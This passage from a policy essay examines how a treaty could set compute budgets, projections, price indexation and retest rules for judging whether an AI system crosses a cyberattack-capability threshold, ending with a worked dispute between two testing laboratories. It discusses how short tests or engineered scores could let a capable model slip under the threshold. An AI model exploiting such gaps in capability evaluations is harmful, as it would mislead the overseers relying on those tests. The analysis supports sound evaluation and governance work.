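A further tenfold increase, to 500 million tokens, would multiply the horizon by 10^0.65, or about 4.5, bringing it to roughly 63 hours. That is more than a week and a half of work for a skilled person.

I would not put much weight on the 63 hours. A power law fits any two points perfectly, so the fit doesn't test whether the power law holds. The 14-hour starting point is also uncertain. If the true horizon at 50 million tokens is 10 hours, the same calculation gives 34 hours at 500 million, and if it is 20 hours, it gives 117. That is more than a threefold range, before allowing for any change in the exponent.

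Another AISI finding suggests a higher number. Across 289 software and cyber tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task grew as the task's length raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If the budget were the only obstacle, ten times as many tokens would let agents solve tasks at least ten times as long. The measured horizon grew more slowly, presumably because succeeding 80% of the time is harder than succeeding once. AISI warns that the variation around this trend is large and that the trend may change as models become more efficient.

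The horizon could also stop growing. Models might hit a limit on how well they keep track of a long job, or the longest tasks might need knowledge they don't have. AISI lists how to estimate high-budget results from lower-budget runs as an open question and says it is developing methods for this.

### How forecasts compared with longer runs

Two studies have checked this kind of forecast against agents' later results in the same runs. ByteDance fitted its curve to the first 6.5 hours of work on EdgeBench and predicted the average score up to 12 hours. The typical error was less than one point for each of the five models.

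Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, ran a harder test. They divided the tasks from two benchmarks into ten categories and predicted each model's average score in each category. For EdgeBench, they used the first eight hours to predict the scores at 10 and 12 hours. For the other benchmark, they used the first 60% of the budget to predict the rest. Their method also used the models' scores on 29 other benchmarks. The typical error averaged 2.3 points across categories, ranging from 0.6 to 4.1. Assuming no improvement after the early period gave an error of 3.1 points, so their method reduced the error by only about a quarter.

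Zheng and colleagues also found that the average score rose from 38 to 45 points between the first interval and the last, while the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores, which then diverged. A rival state that projected one model's result from the average of all models could therefore predict gains for a model that had already stopped improving.

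Early results can be misleading in either direction:

- *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write tasks for other models, gave Kimi K3 45 minutes and then 180. Its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and the set of tasks on which it had done worst improved the most. The first result alone gave no hint of this.
- Long sessions in *When Agents Slow Down* lost their early advantage over separate attempts as the budget grew, so a projection from the early part of a session would have been too high.
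- In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a single agent was ahead of teams of agents for about the first 24 minutes. Two of the teams then overtook it and stayed ahead until the end of the 12-hour test, although the final differences were small.

Some predictions of this kind work. *When Agents Slow Down* used its curves to decide how to divide 100 million tokens on a packing puzzle. The curves predicted that three sessions would be best, and three did better than one long session or ten short ones.

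None of these forecasts extended far beyond the data behind it. ByteDance's went less than twice as far as its data, and Zheng and colleagues' went at most 1.7 times as far. A forecast from $100 to $10 million would have to go 100,000 times as far. A state would spend part of its money on more attempts instead of longer ones. The formulas for repeated attempts can cover some of that spending, but any estimate for the rest would be a guess.

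Testers could check their projection methods against known results. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) does this for methods that predict how well a model will train, by fitting them to low-compute training runs and comparing their predictions with results at 20 times the compute. AISI could do the same with its cyber runs by using scores at up to 2.5 million tokens to predict those at 50 million, also a factor of 20. A stated error range should be at least as wide as the errors found in such a test. It should also cover the predictions of every curve that fits the data about equally well, since a range based on one curve covers only random variation.

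### Runs longer than any in training

A curve fitted to small budgets may also stop holding at a point that outsiders can't see. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) says that some models gain from extra compute only up to the amount they used per task in training, while others keep gaining beyond it. In Tillman's example, a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task benefits from going beyond that to a million only if it is of the second kind. Tillman calls this ability "compute extrapolation" and thinks that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 lacked it, and that developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some kinds of work.

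Tillman sets the boundary at the 99th percentile so that a few unusually long training tasks don't distort the comparison. At most 1% of the training compute goes to tasks that each use more than this amount. Two numbers describe performance beyond the boundary. The ceiling is the multiple of the boundary at which performance stops rising, and the slope is the share of the expected gain that the model achieves.

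In the earlier example, the curve with equal gains per doubling rises from 20% at 50 million tokens to 31% at 500 million. If the training boundary is at 50 million and the slope is 0.5, the model gains half of those 11 points and scores about 25%, which is below the threshold. If the slope is 1, it gains all 11 and crosses the threshold. The runs up to 50 million tokens don't show which slope will apply.

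For the same reason, a projection could be right for one model and wrong for its successor. A developer that trains the next model on longer tasks moves the boundary, and better memory or teams of agents may raise the ceiling. Tillman expects high ceilings to be easier to reach in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where an agent can recognise small steps forward. A plateau in an older model is therefore weak evidence about a newer one in the kind of test that the invented clause uses.

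Only the developer knows how much compute its training tasks used. A treaty could require developers to give inspectors the 99th-percentile figure in confidence. Inspectors still wouldn't know how a model performs above that figure, but they could tell whether a projection goes past it and make sure that at least some test runs do too.

### Whether a ban can rest on a projection

The safest rule for an adjudicator would be to accept only completed runs, because another laboratory can check the log of a successful attack. Using the three curves above, one state could argue for a score of 24% and its rival for 43% from the same data, so a ban based on such estimates would be hard to justify.

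However, if only completed runs count, the largest budget anyone has tested becomes the effective limit. A state could avoid a finding by keeping its tests short, and the first run at a larger budget might be a real attack. This matters most for the state tier, where nobody can run the full budget.

The record so far supports relying on projections a short way beyond the largest tested budget. Up to about one and a half times that budget, typical errors for averages over many tasks ranged from less than one point to about four points. A treaty body could reasonably accept a projection within that range of budgets if it clears the threshold by well over four points and similar forecasts have worked on the same suite.

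A longer projection is too uncertain to justify a permanent ban, but it can justify more testing. If the range of error includes the threshold, the state that wants to deploy the system should have to run a larger test and accept temporary restrictions until it does. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra when it restricted work on the model before confirming that the model had reached the Critical level.

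A state that wants to show its system is below the threshold may not need a projection if it also reports a score that counts cut-off runs as successes. If a model solves 20% of the tasks with one attempt each and 3% of the attempts hit the token cap, that score is 23%, safely below the threshold. If 15% hit the cap, the score is 35%, and the state would have to let those runs continue.

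## Keeping the budget valid as inference gets cheaper

At AISI's average price, an attacker with $1,000 can make 100 attempts at a hacking task. In three years the same money will probably go further, but published price trends differ by a factor of more than 1,000 on how much further. Much of the disagreement comes from using "the price of AI" for three different things:

- The price of a token from one particular model. It changes only when a seller changes its price list.
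- The price of a given level of ability. It can fall while every price list stays the same, if a new model is better than an old one and costs no more.
- The price of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model needs.

### Same model, same ability, same task

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices to measure how token prices changed between January 2025 and July 2026. Individual models' prices, tracked from month to month, fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in natural log terms). The price of a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in log terms). For the second figure, Zhu rated the models on a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores and used a regression to estimate how the price changed at a fixed point on the scale.

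The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly over the period. The whole 40% came from new models that were better than the old ones and launched at similar prices. The 40% figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 10% to 59%.

Zhu has no reliable figure for the price per completed task. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, from August, reported that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew that result in November because the token counts all came from one measurement in the summer of 2026 and so could not show how token use had changed. The August version also gave larger falls in token prices, of 0.10 and 0.73, because its last month of prices came from a different kind of source.

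There is better evidence that token prices are a poor guide to what a task costs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task and compared each pair of models. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, in one case 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more to run, so it must have used about 5.5 times as many tokens.

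### Why the estimates are so far apart

Other researchers measure the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which also reflects how many tokens the model uses. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's latest estimate, that this cost falls thirteenfold per year. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of difficult science questions for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller fall, five- to tenfold per year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

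Part of the gap between these figures and Zhu's 40% comes from the choice of models. Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas the other two studies follow the cheapest models that reach a given score. But even in Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest tokens above a fixed level of ability fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the number of tokens per task, the benchmarks and the period studied.

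Inference costs fall fastest for abilities that models have only recently reached. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on one science benchmark and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Capability thresholds usually concern abilities that models have only just reached, so the faster rates are probably more relevant.

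Averages can also hide how unstable the data are. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that inference prices were falling ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. In MIRI's analysis of Artificial Analysis' main index, the median fall was 73-fold, but the weighted average of the same trends was about 32,000-fold with one unusual score level included and 27-fold without it.

None of these studies priced hacking or laboratory work. The nearest evidence comes from AISI's Zero Energy range, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved for about 40% of GPT-6 Astra's cost, within about three months of the earlier model's release. That is a rapid fall, but results from two models on one range are too few to establish a trend.

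### What $100 buys after three years

If the natural log of a price falls by *r* a year, $100 in three years will buy what costs 100 × e^(3*r*) dollars today. If the price falls by a factor of *f* each year, $100 will buy what costs 100 × *f*^3 dollars today. The table also includes two estimates from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which sorts models by price and estimates how long each group's token prices took to halve.

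| What gets cheaper | Estimate | Yearly fall | Today's cost of what $100 buys in three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens from the same model | Zhu | 7% | $123 |
| Tokens from mid-priced models | Du | 36% | $380 |
| Tokens at a given level of ability | Zhu | 40% | $460 |
| Tokens from cheap models | Du | 47% | $660 |
| A given benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | Fivefold to tenfold | $12,500 to $100,000 |
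| A given benchmark score | Roodman and Bye | Thirteenfold | $220,000 |

With Zhu's withdrawn August figures, the two token results would have been $135 and $890. Du found no clear trend for flagship models, which are most likely to be near a capability threshold.

A treaty body that cleared a model last year needs the first row to work out how many more tokens an attacker can now buy from that model. It needs the last two rows to estimate when an amateur will be able to afford an ability that only a state can afford today. Going from $10 million to $1,000 requires a 10,000-fold fall in cost, which would take four years if costs fell tenfold each year and 18 years if they fell by Zhu's 40% each year.

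Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the newest models was rising between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Testing for a new ability can therefore keep getting more expensive even as the cost of an old one falls sharply.

### How a fixed budget ages

Newer models often need fewer tokens to reach the same score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only threefold, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was almost three times as expensive.

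A budget fixed in tokens still works when models need fewer tokens, because a more efficient model does better under the same cap, as it should. The budget stops being valid when it no longer matches what an attacker can buy. Suppose that today an attempt at a task takes 50 million tokens and costs $10, and that the threshold is written for an attacker with $1,000. Three years later, tokens cost half as much and the latest model needs only 10 million per attempt. An attempt then costs $1, so the attacker can make 1,000. The table shows what each kind of budget would allow the testers, and the chance that a model with a 0.1% success rate per attempt would solve the task.

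| Budget written into the text | Attempts it allows after three years | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 attempts of up to 50 million tokens | 100 | 10% |
| 5 billion tokens in total | 500 | 39% |
| The operations needed for 5 billion tokens today | 500 to 1,000 | 39% to 63% |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |

The fixed number of attempts holds up worst over time. Each attempt finishes early, and the text doesn't let testers use the tokens they save. A drafter who sets the length and number of attempts separately therefore needs a rule for raising the number.

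Whether a budget set in arithmetic operations stays valid depends on why tokens became cheaper. If the new model needs half as many operations per token, the budget keeps pace with what an attacker can run. If chips became cheaper instead, it does no better than a token budget. It also matters how operations are counted. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a tester estimated operations from the chips' rated speed, the same budget would cover about 1.8 times as much agent work a year later.

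The $1,000 budget is set to match what the attacker can spend, although the other problems with money as a unit remain. It accounts only for price changes that come before the test. After testers clear a model, the result goes out of date whatever the unit, because attackers will be able to run the same model for longer as inference gets cheaper.

### Small models with published weights

An outdated budget is a bigger problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can limit the length of runs or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can run the model for as long as they can pay for the compute.

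Extra inference compute can also make up for a smaller training run. MIRI's study, a fellowship project that does not necessarily reflect the institute's views, estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. This is nearly the same ratio as Ord's, since 1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.4.

The study's own example suggests that a smaller increase in inference compute is enough to make up for less training. To score 70% on a science exam, models with the larger training runs needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, which is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. A smaller model also usually needs less compute per token, so the difference in inference compute was probably smaller still.

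Suppose a leading model needs 50 million tokens and $10 for each attempt at a hacking task. By these estimates, an open-weight model with a tenth of the training compute would need 0.7 to 1.25 billion tokens. If its tokens cost a tenth as much, each attempt would cost $14 to $25, and an amateur with $1,000 could afford 40 to 70 attempts. But a laboratory that tested the smaller model with the usual cap of 50 million tokens would stop every attempt at less than a tenth of the tokens it needs, and would probably judge the model to be below the threshold.

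The trade-off may be less favourable to the attacker in practice. MIRI compares two models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one on a scientific coding benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service agents. MIRI tentatively suggests that larger models make better use of extra tokens on hard, long tasks. Breaking into a well-defended network is such a task, so 25 times the tokens might not be enough.

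Open-weight models can also be large. By Epoch AI's measure, the best one in October 2026 matched the hacking ability that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. If a state bans deploying a closed model but not publishing weights, it may therefore have only about half a year before someone publishes a comparable model.

### How the United States kept raising its limits on computer exports

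The United States had a similar problem with computer exports in the 1990s. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, the government announced these limits:

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
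| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, or about 70% a year. The government kept the first figure for almost four years, then changed it five times in two and a half. Congress had slowed the process with a 1997 law that at first required a 180-day wait after the president proposed a higher notification level. If the cost of an ability falls thirteenfold a year, it falls about 3.5-fold during a wait that long.

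The unit, MTOPS, also went out of date. Buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster, so a limit on each machine no longer limited the total. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops. A cap on each run of a model has the same weakness if an attacker can start a thousand more runs.

This precedent is partly encouraging, because a government kept revising a technical figure for many years. But it was under strong pressure to do so, since an outdated export limit was too strict and computer makers lost sales until the government raised it. A test budget instead becomes too lenient as it ages, so developers and states that want to deploy a model gain from leaving it alone, and no company loses sales as a result. If a treaty requires its parties to agree on every increase, its budget will probably end up years out of date.

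### A price index in the text

Indexing the attempt budget to the cost of inference would let it rise without a new negotiation. The treaty could set an attacker's budget in dollars, say $10,000, and a treaty body could convert it into a number of attempts every few months. If the cost of a standard run fell from $10 to $8, the number of attempts would rise from 1,000 to 1,250.

Drafters should update the token budget using plain token prices, not an index that adjusts for ability. A better model already scores higher in testing, so also multiplying its token budget by 4.6, the three-year change in Zhu's ability-adjusted index, would count the improvement twice.

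Avoiding that adjustment also avoids an argument about benchmarks, because two states could agree almost completely about which models are better and still calculate very different budgets. Zhu suspected that six of the ten benchmarks linking the capability scale over time had leaked into training data, and recalculated the scale without them. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the yearly price fall shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 under one method and from 0.75 to 0.35 under another.

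Token prices are also an imperfect index because developers can raise them. Willison noted that two of Google's Gemini 4 models were due to double in price on 1 December 2026. An index based on either model would have halved the budget that day. The treaty body should therefore use the average cost of a standard run on several leading models, so that no developer can cut its own test budget by raising its prices. It could also raise the budget as soon as prices fall but lower it only if a price increase lasts for a year.

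The average price customers pay is a poor substitute. Fortune (2026) reports, using data from the payments company Ramp, that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, 41% less than in March. But the share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. Some of the price drop may therefore be due to businesses switching to cheaper models, which does not help an attacker who wants the best one.

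An index also does nothing for models that have already passed, unless the text says that a higher budget means a new test.

### Testing at the budget expected later

Testers can instead use the budget an attacker is likely to have at the end of the model's life. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that preparing for new abilities is difficult because models do better when more is spent on running them, and the price of any given level of performance then falls quickly. An expensive run today therefore shows what many people will be able to afford later.

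The forecast has to be about the model under test. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the 7% figure applies, and an attacker with the same money will get about 23% more tokens in three years. Testers can easily add that much to the budget. If the weights are published, anyone running them can also benefit from cheaper chips, even if no company cuts its prices.

The study by Gundlach and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much inference prices fall for someone using old weights. They attribute a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, but much of this comes from better-trained models, which don't help someone with old weights. Dividing the threefold fall out of their total leaves a 1.7-fold to 3.3-fold yearly fall from cheaper hardware and stronger competition, or between fivefold and 37-fold over three years. The lower end is more likely for open-weight models, because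 their prices are already close to the cost of running them.

In the three-tier version of the invented clause, clearing a model for the criminal group tier costs about $3.1 million. Even five times as many attempts would raise that to about $15 million at today's prices. That may be reasonable before an irreversible release, but it would be hard to justify for a hosted model that testers can check again next year.

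Published weights can also be used indefinitely, so the text would have to set a forecast period, such as three years. The forecast would not cover later years, but by then better open-weight models will probably be available anyway.

### A safety multiple

A safety multiple is simpler. Testers multiply the attacker's estimated budget by a fixed number, such as ten, to cover anything the estimate missed, which could include cheaper tokens, a richer attacker or better software around the model.

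If only prices changed, a tenfold margin would last 33 years for a hosted model at Zhu's rate of 7% a year. For a model with published weights, it would last between two and four and a half years, using the range above. A new method could use up part of the margin at any time. For example, a scaffold that did the same work with a fifth of the tokens would reduce the margin from tenfold to twofold.

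The disadvantage is that a multiple works like a lower threshold. For AISI's hypothetical model, a tenfold multiple would add about 18 points to the score. A model that scores 15% at the attacker's real budget would score 33%, so the 30% clause would ban it. The state that wants to deploy it could fairly complain that no attacker can get that score from the model yet.

Drafters should therefore state the multiple as a separate number rather than including it in the estimate of the attacker's resources. The parties can then debate how cautious to be without reopening the estimate of what criminals can afford. A multiple of two or three is easier to defend for hosted models, and a larger one for models with published weights.

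### Retests when prices or methods change

A treaty can also require a new test when something relevant changes, such as inference prices or methods. This adds no testing while they stay the same, and it relies on evidence instead of a forecast.

Fixed review dates are a poor substitute for triggers because prices tend to fall in steps. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the total fall in Zhu's ability-adjusted index, which did not fall between January and July 2026. An annual review could come just before a sharp drop or during a year when prices did not fall. A fixed date is still useful as a backstop in case nobody notices that a trigger has been met.

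A price trigger should use the cost of a whole run. When Anthropic cut the price of cached input for Claude Fable 5.1, the cost of the long agent run in the earlier example fell by a third. A trigger based on the headline price per token would not have gone off.

How far the price has to fall before a result expires should depend on how close the model scored to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30% and a model gains about five points each time its budget doubles. If it scored 27%, one halving of the price could put it over the threshold. If it scored 10%, reaching the threshold would take four halvings, or a sixteenfold fall. Testers could use the slope of the model's capability curve to calculate the price at which each result expires, and publish it. If the curve is still getting steeper, they would have to set an earlier expiry.

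New methods are harder to watch for because they don't appear on a price list. The treaty body could keep a small set of tasks that the model narrowly failed and try each important new public scaffold on them. With 20 tasks, five attempts at each and $10 per attempt, a check would cost $1,000. If the model started to solve several of these tasks, the body would order a full retest, since 20 tasks are too few to measure the new score. The check would catch the most likely way for a cleared model to cross the threshold, but it would miss a method that helps only with tasks the model used to fail badly.

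The body would need a right to keep testing old models, including versions without safeguards. Otherwise the developer could retire the test version and leave the public one running.

A hosted model probably needs only a price trigger, this kind of check, and a small multiple to cover the time a retest takes. If the model crosses the threshold, its developer can restrict it the same day. For published weights, a failed retest comes too late, so the test before release has to include most of the margin. A treaty could also require the developer to offer the model only as a hosted service for the first six months. This would give outsiders time to find better ways of running it, and the testers could use those methods before deciding whether the weights may be released.

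## Writing the clause and judging a disputed result

The hypothetical clause began as a single sentence that two laboratories could apply with opposite results. To ensure that both reach the same verdict, its drafters have to settle nine more points. A state that wants to deploy a model would prefer to leave most of them open.

### The full clause

> If a system completes at least 30% of the tasks in the agreed cyberattack suite without human help, the state responsible for it shall apply the restrictions in paragraph 6.
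>
> 1. **Test suite.** Testers use the 100 secret tasks in the version of the suite in force when testing begins. If the treaty body withdraws a faulty task, the 30% applies to the tasks that remain.
> 2. **Limit per attempt.** An attempt ends when the system and its subagents have together read and written 50 million tokens, including hidden reasoning, reread text and summaries. The scaffold summarises the record whenever the record passes 130,000 tokens.
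> 3. **Number of attempts.** The system may make 100 attempts per task in the individual tier, 1,000 in the criminal group tier and 1 million in the state tier. Each attempt starts on a fresh copy of the practice network. Testers may stop once they reach the confidence level in paragraph 7.
> 4. **Success rule.** An attempt succeeds if the system breaks into the practice computer and submits the hidden string. It fails only if the system reaches the token limit, or gives up after two prompts to continue. A task counts as completed in a tier if the system has at least a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in that tier's number of attempts.
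> 5. **Feedback allowed.** The system may submit up to 15 strings per attempt. Testers tell it whether each string is correct and give no other hints.
> 6. **Adversary tier.** The tiers represent attackers who can spend $1,000, $10,000 and $10 million on compute for one task. Testers use the best public scaffold in the individual tier and custom software in the others. If the system reaches 30% in the individual tier, the state may not deploy it. If it reaches 30% in the criminal group tier but not the individual tier, the state may offer it only to vetted customers. The state must notify the other parties and protect the weights unless it shows that the system stays below 30% in the state tier.
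> 7. **Confidence level.** A finding in the individual or criminal group tier requires 95% confidence that the system completes at least 30% of the tasks, or that it completes fewer. Until the evidence reaches that level, the state may offer the system only to vetted customers.
> 8. **Indexation.** Every three months, the treaty body updates each tier's number of attempts by dividing the tier's dollar budget by the average cost of a standard run on several leading models. It raises the number at once, but lowers it only after prices have stayed higher for a year. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers use five times the number.
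> 9. **Retest trigger.** A clearance lapses after 12 months. It lapses earlier if the cost of a run falls to the expiry price in the test report, or if a new public scaffold lets the system solve several tasks it had narrowly failed. It also lapses if the developer changes the model, or sells a product that runs it with more compute or better software than the testers used.

The restriction in paragraph 7 puts the burden of proof, and with it the cost of testing, on the state that wants a clearance.

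The confidence level applies to the number of tasks because proof about each task separately would cost far more. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance, and a claim about the number of tasks is easy to confuse with a claim about each one. Suppose a system has solved ten of the 100 tasks. To reach the line in the individual tier, it would need at least an even chance of solving each of 20 more within 100 attempts, which means a success rate of at least 0.69% per attempt. If 20 such tasks existed, 22 attempts at each of the remaining 90 would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. So 1,980 failures, costing about $20,000, would clear the system in that tier. The cost rises to $307,000 only for a system that has already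 solved 29 tasks, because one more would bring it to the line.

The laboratories also need practice tasks that are not in the suite. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, tells testers to adjust their prompts and settings on different tasks from the ones they report. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. If the laboratories divided the treaty's suite this way, the verdict would depend on 20 to 30 tasks, each worth three to five percentage points.

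### A shorter clause with an annex

The drafters could instead agree on a standard and leave every number to a technical annex:

> No state shall deploy a system that gives an attacker of modest means a realistic chance of breaking into well-defended computer networks. A technical annex sets the tests, the budgets and the evidence required. The treaty body reviews the annex every six months and may amend it by a two-thirds majority. A result under the annex is strong but not conclusive evidence of compliance or breach.

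The full clause is more certain. A developer can work out before a release whether its model will pass, and an adjudicator has little room to favour one side. But a developer can also aim for 29%, and the drafters need a new agreement to change anything that paragraph 8 does not index.

The short clause is harder to game, because a model that scores 29% on the official tasks and breaks into real networks still violates it. It is also easier to keep current. Caparelli Piochi makes a similar argument about the EU Code, proposing that regulators add rules on inference budgets in technical annexes, which would not require a research breakthrough. But "modest means" and "realistic chance" are as open to dispute as "many" in OpenAI's Critical threshold. States that distrust each other would be leaving the decision to whoever interprets those words, and a two-thirds majority could rewrite the annex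 to target one rival's model.

It would probably work best to combine the two, with the short standard in the treaty and the nine paragraphs in the annex. A score proved to be above the threshold would be conclusive. A score below it would create a presumption that the state may deploy the model, which other parties could rebut only with specified kinds of evidence, such as a much higher score on fresh tasks. Amendments would apply only to tests that begin after the vote. Developers would know in advance what gets a model banned, but could not rely on a score they had engineered.

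### When OpenAI and Epoch AI got different scores

Evaluators have already had disputes like the one between Laboratories A and B. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems on FrontierMath. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of about 10% from its own test of the released model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

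Dataconomy reports several reasons for the difference. OpenAI's research chief had said that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The version on sale used less compute than the one OpenAI had shown in December, and OpenAI had tuned it for speed and everyday use. With a threshold of 20%, o3 would therefore have scored above it in December and below it in April, without either organisation necessarily having made a mistake. A clause has to specify which version of a system testers should use as well as how much compute it may use.

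A dispute over the smaller o3-mini was harder to resolve. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported a score of 32% on the first attempt, with a tool for running code, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software or more compute, or that the two had used different sets of problems. It could not tell which explanation was right because it lacked "full insight into their methods".

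Such gaps are not typical of all tests. When Epoch AI compared developers' own scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its measurements on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, most matched closely. Answering one question leaves much less room for differences in budget and software than a long agent task does.

A benchmark can also change after a result. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Paragraph 1 therefore fixes the version of the suite and allows the treaty body to withdraw faulty tasks. If ten of the 100 hacking tasks were impossible, a system that solved 27 of the other 90 would score 27% if the faulty tasks still counted and 30% if the treaty body withdrew them.

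### Judging 12% against 40%

Suppose the state that wants to deploy a model hires Laboratory A, which makes one attempt at each task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and reports that the model solved 12% of them. A rival hires Laboratory B, which makes ten attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports 40%.

The adjudicator should first check whether the results conflict. B's logs record when each success came, so the adjudicator can rescore the attempts under A's rules. Suppose 240 of B's 1,000 attempts succeeded, 130 of them within the first 2.5 million tokens. A single attempt then succeeds 13% of the time under A's limit. This is consistent with A's 12 successes in 100 attempts, which are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 20%. The larger limit raises the rate to 24%, and the extra attempts account for the remaining 16 points.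 Both laboratories measured the model correctly, so the dispute is about the rule.

| Wording | Result that governs | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original clause, with no budget | Neither; both tests fit the words | Deadlock, though "can complete" favours B |
| 2.5 million tokens, one attempt | A's 12% | Deployment |
| 50 million tokens, one attempt | The 24% average in B's logs | Deployment |
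| 50 million tokens, ten attempts, one success enough | B's 40% | Ban |
| Full clause | B's 40 solved tasks | Ban |
| Short clause without a current annex | Probably B's, since its ten attempts cost about $100 per task | Probably a ban |

The full clause allows 100 attempts in the individual tier. B made only ten, but its result is still enough to prove its case. Suppose the model met the even-chance rule on only 29 tasks and fell just short on the other 71. It would have a 6.7% chance of solving each of those 71 at least once in ten attempts. B would then expect to solve at most about 34 tasks, and its chance of solving 40 or more would be below 1%. Its chance of solving 37 or more would be about 10%, so if B had solved only 37, it would have needed more attempts to prove its case.

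A's result cannot outweigh this. Suppose A stopped 60 of its 88 unsuccessful attempts at 2.5 million tokens. Under paragraph 4 those 60 don't count as failures, because they ended long before the limit. The other 28 count, but one failed attempt at a task rules out only success rates above 95%. To clear the model in the individual tier after it solved 12 tasks, A would need to run 25 attempts at the full limit on each of the other 88, and every attempt would have to fail. These attempts would cost about $22,000, and B's logs already show that many would succeed.

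A success within the budget shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers, with this software, did not get it to do so. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate does not show whether better engineering would let the model solve more. Ordinary faults also cause failures. In AISI's joint exercise, the agents ran into bugs in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved by other routes, which a more capable model would probably have found.

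The adjudicator still has to establish that B's successes are real. A success does not count if an engineer helped, the model found the string on a web page, or B exceeded the token limit. If five of the 40 solved tasks were excluded for these reasons, the remaining 35 would no longer prove the case with only ten attempts per task. The software B used also matters. If B needed a custom scaffold, its result applies to the criminal group tier, and the state could still offer the model to vetted customers.

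### The records an adjudicator needs

Without B's logs, the adjudicator could not have found the 13% and 24% figures or seen that the laboratories agreed. A treaty should require the following records for every attempt, including those a laboratory abandoned or left out of its score.

| Record | What it lets the adjudicator check |
| --- | --- |
| Full log of the model's reasoning, commands and results | Human help, cheating or leaked answers |
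| Token counts by type, with times, including subagents | Whether the attempt stayed within the limit, and the score at smaller budgets |
| Reason the run ended | Whether the model gave up or the testers stopped it |
| Exact model version, provider and active safeguards | Whether testers had the system that the state will deploy |
| Scaffold version, prompts, tools and reasoning settings | Whether another laboratory can repeat the test |
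| Test computers, server errors and response times | Whether faulty equipment caused failures |
| Suite version and grading decisions | Whether a task or its grading was faulty |
| Test plan and every setting tried | Whether the laboratory chose the result it wanted |
| Cost and price list | When the clearance expires |

Equipment belongs on the list because it can affect the score. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates on agent tests vary with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it has not formally measured the effect.

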